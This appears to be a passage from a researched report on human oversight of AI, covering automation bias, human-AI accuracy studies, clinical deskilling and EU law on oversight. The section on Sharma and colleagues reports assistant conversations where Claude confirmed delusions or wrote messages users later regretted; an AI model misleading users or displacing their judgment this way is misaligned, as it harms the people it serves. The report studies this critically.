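| Stated reasons for exclusion | Grounds for challenging an exclusion | Whether anyone has time to read them |
| User-chosen ranking goals | A say in what the filter is for | How well the filter serves that goal |

An adjustable threshold is useful only if people can see the trade-offs at each setting. In *Prospective evaluation*, the software picked out 1,345 examinations for an extra look at a sensitive setting, and radiologists found 11 more cancers as a result. In a simulation of a stricter setting, it picked out 896 examinations, which included 10 of the 11 cancers. Finding the eleventh cancer took 449 more looks, or about seven hours at 59 seconds each. Many screening programmes might think that worthwhile, but the programme would normally make that choice, not the radiologist who does the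 looking.

People may have access to everything a filter hides, but using that access takes time. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, participants could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, yet their exposure to them fell by 91.2%. Most participants noticed no change, so few can have known there was anything to look for. In the worked example, reading all 9,000 hidden cases at 59 seconds each would take almost 150 hours, which would defeat the purpose of the filter.

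The random audit of 900 cases would take about 15 hours. Auditors can find more by checking cases where the software and a person disagree. In the NHS trial, the software and the radiologist's report differed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of them. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action in 4,994, or 19%, though the original report may already have called for it in some cases. (The paper's summary gives 23.9%, which appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed.)

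Reviewing disagreements between a person and the software requires the person to read every case first, and it can't catch anything they both missed. In the trial, both had called the X-ray normal for 33 of the 558 lung cancers. These patients waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Having another person recheck a random sample of cases might catch some such cases.

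Settling disagreements also takes time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated that replacing one of two readers with AI would cut ordinary readings by 46.4% but increase the readings needed to settle disagreements by 60.3%. It counted each of these extra readings as five ordinary ones. Total reading time would fall by 32.1%, because settling more disagreements would use up a good part of the saving.

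It is harder to explain why a case was left out than why one was included. In MASAI, the program could circle a suspicious spot on a high-scoring image, but it gave only a number for a low-scoring one. Reading a reason for each of the 9,000 hidden cases would take 12.5 hours at five seconds apiece, nearly as long as auditing 900 of them properly. A general statement of the filter's limits would be quicker to read. One line saying that the software can't compare earlier images would help every reviewer judge when to be sceptical. The extra information that helped people in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment concerned advice on the screen, not cases the aid had left out.

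Letting people choose a ranking's goal does the most to restore their autonomy, because they could pick one whose purpose they endorse. Choosing once would take seconds. The researchers assigned the rankings in both feed experiments, so neither shows what people would choose. People might keep the default, as they often did with the robot arm's assistance dial. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment also reported slightly worse experiences with the rankings that reduced hostility. Many might therefore switch back, which would respect their autonomy but lose the small benefit.

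A screening programme can't give each radiologist the same freedom, because a woman's chance of a second reading would then depend on who was on shift. Its radiologists would have to agree on a goal, and would need audit results to know what they were agreeing to.

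## Do people catch the AI's errors, and do they keep the skill to do so?

Software often shows a person its own answer along with the case. The person relies on it well if they accept the answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Doing only one of these is easy, because the person can accept every answer or reject every answer. Telling right answers from wrong ones is harder, and a human check improves decisions only if the person does it well enough.

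### How good does the checker have to be?

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A person reviews every answer. She overrides 40% of the wrong ones, which corrects 40 answers, and 8% of the right ones, which spoils 72. Their joint accuracy is:

0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 86.8%

The AI alone would have scored 90%. She rarely rejected a correct answer, but the AI gave nine correct answers for every wrong one, so she had more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

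In general, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that she overrides, and f the share of its correct answers that she overrides. Joint accuracy is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c, which is higher than a when:

c / f > a / (1 − a)

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she improves accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In the example she is only five times as likely. She would match the AI's accuracy if she caught 72% of the errors, or if she rejected only 4.4% of the correct answers. The table shows how the same person would affect accuracy with other AIs.

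| AI's accuracy | c / f needed to break even | Joint accuracy | Effect of her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 81.6% | +1.6 points |
| 90% | 9 | 86.8% | −3.2 points |
| 95% | 19 | 89.4% | −5.6 points |
| 99% | 99 | 91.5% | −7.5 points |

Real people would probably override a better AI less often, so the losses in the lower rows may be exaggerated. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If missing an AI error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as overriding a correct answer, her 40 corrections outweigh her 72 new mistakes. That could easily be true if the AI's errors are missed cancers and hers are unnecessary follow-up tests. But when a question has more than two possible answers, she may reject the AI's wrong answer and still not find the right one.

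### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. They compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

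On average, people working with AI did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse), but 0.64 better than people alone. So AI usually helped people, but adding people to an AI that outperformed them usually made the results worse.

People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

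The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people choose from fixed options, and gained 0.19 on creating things, such as text or images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 worse than the better of people or AI alone. Removing outliers shrank that loss to 0.20. The two confidence intervals overlap, so these figures don't show that the loss has grown.

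In the newer experiments, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, which had made no significant difference in the older ones. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, an arrangement that only three of the older experiments used. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments that include explanations may also differ in other ways. In addition, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only small samples of that work.

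An experiment with a newer model shows why it is hard to gain accuracy by combining human and AI answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on factual knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The model got 68.9% right, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of the people. A rule that sent each question to whichever side seemed more reliable, based on confidence, raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of questions, and the rule couldn't identify those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

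Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, with reasons. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question in the 122 tested. About two thirds of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where people adopted its correct suggestions. People did not improve significantly on questions the AI got wrong.

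People do sometimes catch the AI's errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether claims met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter against someone who never responds to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they generally did better than either alone and caught most of its mistakes. Perhaps this was because they could check each requirement against the documents, which is easier than judging a whole answer at once.

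These comparisons also set a standard that doesn't suit every workplace. If the law or ordinary caution requires a person to decide, the AI can't be used alone, so the relevant result is that people decide better with AI than without it. But a company can't then claim that the person is there to improve on the AI's accuracy unless it has measured whether she does.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

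Automation bias can make people follow a wrong recommendation. It can also make them overlook something because the software didn't flag it, even though the evidence is in front of them. (Cases that a filter never shows are a separate problem, since no amount of attention would reveal them.)

Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even when they know how these systems work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that compared doctors who received error-free advice from a language model with doctors whose advice contained errors. Both groups could choose whether to consult it. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% and the second about 14 points less. Because both groups had access to AI, the trial measured the harm done by wrong advice, although the newsletter attributes the drop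 to "AI exposure".

People also struggle to notice when this happens to them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI; 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy didn't change, but the students did not seem able to tell whether that influence had helped. Asking people whether AI improves their work is therefore a poor way to find out if it does.

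Inexperience makes people depend more on AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to check. Junior doctors with difficult cases therefore have the most to gain from good advice but are also the most likely to be misled by bad advice.

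People can also make the opposite error and reject good advice. This is sometimes called algorithm aversion when they turn against software after seeing it make a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from AI. They missed 3.9% of the chances to adopt a correct answer, and abandoned a correct answer of their own because of the AI's advice 1.7% of the time. Strong teams tended to trust the AI too little and weak ones too much. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and another gave the correct one, the team missed the correct advice 64.5% of the time. The teams trusted the AI that agreed with them in those cases, so aversion to AI doesn't explain the error.

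A warning to be sceptical can't fix both errors, accepting wrong answers and overriding right ones. In the 1,000-question example, suppose a warning makes the person override 50% more of both the right and the wrong answers. She then corrects 60 wrong answers but overrides 108 right ones, and joint accuracy falls to 85.2%. To help, a remedy has to make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

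### Which remedies work?

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice, using questions chosen so that the AI was right on exactly six out of ten. One experiment used visual patterns with a missing panel to work out, and another used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 people. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw an explanation or the probability that the AI gave to each option.

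| Task and added information | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

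On the puzzles, people with any form of AI help did far better than people without it, who scored 24.6%. The differences between the forms of help were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, people who saw the AI's own explanations clearly did best and scored above the AI's 60%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

The contrast could come from the task, because a verbal argument is easier to check against the question than a description of a pattern is. It could also come from the model, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations and ChatGPT-5 wrote the ones for the logic questions.

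The best result also depends on the AI being fairly inaccurate. People who saw explanations of the logic questions were 4.4 times as likely to replace a wrong AI answer with the right one as to depart from a correct answer. To be more accurate than the AI alone, they need a ratio above 1.5 when the AI is 60% accurate, and above 9 when it is 90% accurate. If they behaved the same way with a 90% accurate AI, their joint accuracy would be 85%, lower than the AI's own.

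Explanations can also make people more certain without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues had another 27 people solve puzzles alone, then shown the AI's answer, then shown an explanation, and let them change their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

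Showing people the evidence may be safer than explaining the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a document. Those who saw the most relevant passages worked faster than those who had the full text, and the quality of their work was comparable. Those who saw a language model's opinion on whether the document supported the answer were also fast, but they trusted that opinion too much and became less accurate.

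Probabilities help only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues tested a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top choice was far ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, better than any group achieved. But they calculated this after the experiment, and the same idea barely helped in Xu and colleagues' study, where the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. People rated the probabilities the clearest form of help on the puzzles, but on the logic questions they rated the AI's explanations clearest.

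Deciding before seeing the advice protects a person's own judgment, though people may then hold to it too firmly. In the three-step experiment, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. People had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet their final answers were right less than 50% of the time, so many of them rejected advice they should have taken. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders in a randomised trial with doctors. According to *AI Consilium*'s summary, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with it did not clearly outperform the AI alone. The order may matter more for recording the doctor's independent judgment, which a hospital needs to know whether she is improving the results.

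In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to get people to think before relying on an AI's advice: making them wait for it, asking them to decide first, and showing it only on request. Together, these methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

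A ten-second delay on each of 1,000 cases totals about 2.8 hours, mostly spent on answers that were right anyway. It makes more sense to delay only the cases where a mistake would be serious or the AI has a record of being wrong.

### Less practice, harder cases

These remedies all assume the person could recognise an error if she looked properly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation may undermine that ability. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with what they can't, which is often the hardest part of the job. They also ask her to monitor a system they installed because it does the work better than she does. Her skills fade without use, and she is likely to need them when something has gone wrong and the job is unusually difficult.

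People also lose awareness, a problem Mica Endsley called the automation conundrum. A more reliable AI makes this worse, because errors become too rare to keep people watching for them. Someone who reviews 50 cases a day will encounter, on average, five errors a day if the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, one every two days at 1%, and one every 20 working days at 0.1%. By the earlier formula, at 0.1% she would improve the results only if she were more than 999 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

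Lost awareness and lost skill need different remedies. An operator who has stopped watching his cobot can respond to an alarm when it halts, because he still knows how to restart it. An alarm is much less useful to someone who has forgotten how to do the work. Practice without the AI might preserve people's skills, although evidence from medicine suggests it may not be that simple.

### Do doctors find less when the AI is off?

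During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Software can draw a box on the live video around anything that looks like one. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and one standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a high detection rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

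Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after adjustment for other factors.

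This result is worrying because it concerns experienced doctors and an outcome that matters to patients. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so detection might have fallen because of the season, some other trend, or a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI. Three months on either side is also a short time to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary dip.

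In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
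| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Individually, six doctors found less, five found more and two stayed about the same.

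The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. The Polish doctors may therefore have picked up a habit of searching less, without losing the ability to recognise a polyp.

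The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also lasted more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unassisted detection over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better independent work later, but it compared only six doctors.

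It is therefore too early to say that AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy. But if the Polish result is real, occasional practice without AI may not prevent the loss, because those doctors were still doing colonoscopies without it and found less in them. A hospital that schedules unassisted sessions to maintain skill should measure what doctors find in them, since any decline would harm patients.

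### When people hand over their own judgment

A polyp is either there or not, so researchers can count how often a doctor misses one. People also ask AI assistants whether to leave a partner or what to write to a parent, and such questions may have no correct answer that is the same for everyone. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure what can go wrong there. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

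- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are not authentically her own;
- her actions don't fit her values.

A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's delusion could distort her beliefs, and one that writes every message to her boyfriend could distort her actions. The study counted disempowerment as having happened only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user expressing regret.

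The sample was 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. A Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest, so that the researchers did not have to read people's chats. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted out of line with their values appeared in 0.018%. Some had sent messages the AI wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me".

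Averages don't show the large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Even a rate of 0.076% would amount to 76,000 conversations a day if an assistant had 100 million.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The model had changed, but the people who left ratings, or their willingness to confide in it, may have changed too.

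Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than average. Their ratings were lower when they showed signs of having acted against their values, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Like the medical students, these users may not have noticed that the AI had misled them. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings could therefore reward the behaviour it should be trying to prevent.

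The figures are rough. They cover one company's assistant, and two of the four researchers work for that company. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a difference of one level can be large. Each conversation was also rated on its own, so someone who regretted a message a week later and never told the AI would not count. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the rates of actual disempowerment are probably minimums.

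### Delegation that a person would endorse

Relying on someone else's judgment is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or losing a skill as disempowerment in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can be acting on her own values, as long as the doctor is serving the patient's interests. A sailor who has GPS may not care that she has forgotten how to navigate by the stars.

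One test of meaningful human control is whether a person who delegates a decision to an AI would still do so if she knew how often it was wrong and whose goals it served. A radiologist might gladly let software order her reading list, but object on learning that it puts some urgent cases at the end. Another test is whether she could tell that something had gone wrong and take back control of the decision.

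People can keep the skill to work without an AI and still use it in ways they don't endorse, or the reverse. Someone who immediately regrets sending a message the AI wrote could have written her own, but she let the AI speak for her in a way she doesn't endorse. A doctor may fully endorse using AI in colonoscopies because it helps her patients, and still lose the habit of searching that she needs to find the polyps it misses. A GPS error that puts a ship on dry land is obvious to the sailor, but an unmarked polyp looks like normal bowel to a doctor who has stopped searching.

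## What does the law require of human oversight, and who is blamed when it fails?

The EU's AI Act will soon require many organisations to have somebody watching for an AI's errors, although people often miss them. The Act calls this human oversight, meaning the arrangements that let people monitor, interpret, override or stop a system. The requirement applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes software that assesses who qualifies for public benefits and AI that performs a safety function in certain products.

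### The five powers in Article 14

Article 14 of the Act contains the main rule. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias);
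- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so Article 14 does not require a person to approve everything a system does. It fixes the number of overseers only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. For these systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this for police and border control.

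Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because someone who knows about the bias can still miss an error. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Without clear standards, a regulator will struggle to tell a company with capable overseers from one that has only told its staff about automation bias.

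### The provider's duties and the deployer's

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might build an override button and specify that a reviewer must see the original documents.

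Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Article 26 does not require deployers to give human overseers enough time, unless "support" includes it. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an office could allow only two minutes per case even if the provider has designed an excellent review screen.

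### When the duties start, and what happens to machines

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
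| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| New rules for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' older high-risk systems | By 2 August 2030 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same model are also exempt. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. A benefits office that installs ranking software in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply.

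Under the Omnibus, most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, but warns that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

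The European Union requires the new machinery rules to reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, along with four other articles, but not Article 26. The manufacturer's duty under Article 14 to make oversight possible should therefore apply to cobots, but the employer's duty under Article 26 to ensure that overseers have competence, training and authority may not. General workplace safety law requires training anyway.

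### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers a robot arm whether or not it contains AI. It also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", such as an arm that keeps learning on the job. Its safety annex requires that such a machine never act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct it at all times to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could cause a hazard, even while it is learning. A worker's pushes therefore must not teach an arm to ignore its minimum distance.

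According to the European Parliament, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, so manufacturers can't simply certify these components themselves. The wording leaves room for argument about whether the rule covers a neural network that doesn't change after it is trained in the factory.

In shared workspaces, manufacturers must address the psychological stress of interacting with a machine as well as the risk of contact. They must also consider several ergonomic principles, including avoiding "a machine-determined work rate" and, where relevant, having a self-evolving machine communicate what it is going to do and why. The worker with a sore wrist could cite the work-rate principle against a robot arm that sets her pace all day. But the principle is only one consideration in reducing strain as far as possible, so it does not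 guarantee her control over the arm's speed.

The rules on stopping are much firmer. Every workstation needs a stop control that overrides the start controls, and once someone gives the stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. The off-switch examples supported this unconditional rule. But the emergency stop may only back up other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't use the button as a reason to leave out a sensor.

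Another ergonomic principle is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This could conflict with Article 14, which calls for overseers to monitor a system for anomalies. When the Commission combines the two sets of rules, it could resolve the conflict by having the machine check itself and alert the worker, so that the worker doesn't have to watch the robot arm all day.

### When a score is the decision

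Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

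The word "solely" suggests that an organization could easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

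The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would have to explain it but couldn't, because it didn't have the information.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision. Article 22 prohibits such scoring in principle if clients such as banks give the score "a determining role" in granting credit, according to the court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The German court still had to assess whether national law contained a valid exception. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, describes the test as whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score and notes that the prohibition applies even if nobody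 invokes it. This was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The judgment matters for filtering software because its test is what determines the outcome, not who gives final approval. It leaves open how often a person must depart from a score before the score is no longer decisive. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that the score is decisive, since a careful reviewer may rarely find reason to override accurate scores.

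### Can people use these powers in the time they have?

Suppose a housing fund can pay 40 of 200 applicants. Software ranks them by need, and a benefits officer has one seven-hour day to approve the list. She needs 15 minutes to check a file properly, so she can check 28.

The worker at the bench works with a robot arm that uses AI to detect people and adjusts its speed five times a second. Suppose the future machinery rules repeat Article 14's five powers unchanged.

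| Power | Worker beside the arm | Officer with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Can learn the sensor's limits beforehand, but can't watch it while fitting parts | Can learn the software's limits beforehand, but may miss a pattern across 200 files |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Might stop her from trusting the arm around a hidden hand | Might make her sceptical, but gives her no more time |
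| Interpret the output | Sees the arm slow down, but perhaps not why | Can do this only if the ranking comes with usable reasons |
| Override | Can't override a single adjustment in time | Can do this with good reason for about 28 applicants |
| Stop | Can do this, but the arm keeps moving briefly | Can do this if the office has another way to allocate the money |

The worker needs a quarter of a second to press the stop button. In that time the arm adjusts its speed at least once more and, at half a metre per second, travels 12.5 cm. It then needs another 12.5 cm to stop, given the reaction and braking times used earlier. If the arm fails to detect her hand and starts towards it from less than 25 cm away, the stop button can't prevent contact.

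The officer could check the 14 applicants just above the cut-off and the 14 just below it. That would catch some mistakes near the cut-off, but it would miss an applicant whom the software wrongly ranked 150th. Checking only the 40 winners would take ten hours. If she spread her day evenly over all 200 files, each would get 2.1 minutes.

The two people therefore need different remedies. Checking all 200 files would take 50 hours, or just over seven working days, so the office could enable the officer to use her powers by assigning more staff or moving the deadline. Extra staff would not help the worker, who depends on limits that somebody else has set and tested. Article 14 allows oversight to vary with the context, so leaving individual adjustments to the machine could be lawful. The people who set the limits would then need the understanding and authority that Article 14 requires of overseers.

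The SCHUFA judgment may also help the 172 applicants whose files the officer never checks. The ranking determines their results even though her name is on the list, so any of them could argue that the decision was automated. The office might reply that a law authorises such decisions, but Article 22 then requires that law to include suitable safeguards.

### The moral crumple zone

If the arm crushes the worker's hand, an investigator may find that she had completed the training and had a stop button within reach. If a family in desperate need gets no money, the officer's signature is on the list. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest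 person. Unlike the responsibility gap discussed earlier, where nobody can fairly be blamed, a moral crumple zone involves blaming someone unfairly.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash often emphasised the pilots' errors. Elish argues that automation helped create the conditions for those errors by leaving pilots little practice at flying by hand and then returning control to them in a confusing emergency.

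The concept allows that operators can be at fault. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but had not classified her correctly, and they criticised how Uber supervised its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job around a task people do badly, watching a system that rarely needs intervention.

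European law offers some protection against this kind of blame. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, so a benefits office that blames an officer who had no real authority would be admitting that it had broken Article 26. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors don't lead to hazardous situations. Reaching behind the arm when a part jams is a foreseeable error, and a manufacturer that blames a worker for it may have to explain why the design didn't allow for it.

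Proving any of this requires records. The Machinery Regulation requires makers of self-evolving machines to enable the recording of data on safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the only stated purpose of these records is to show a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms, and the provision gives an injured worker no right to them. She may be able to get evidence through the courts, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets judges order manufacturers to disclose it. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026.

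### Can an oversight rule make a bad system look acceptable?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as judging when to override an algorithm. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms on the assurance that a person will catch the mistakes. He also argued that the policies let agencies and software companies pass responsibility to front-line staff.

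In the housing example, critics might object that the ranking relies on old data or measures need badly. The office could truthfully reply that an officer approves every list, but this would not answer the objection, since she can check only 28 files and the quality of the ranking matters most for the files she doesn't check.

Green proposes moving the burden from the officer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. This process would be slower, and agencies might struggle to run good experiments before a system is in use. Still, given the evidence on how well people catch errors, agencies have little reason to assume that a reviewer will improve the results.

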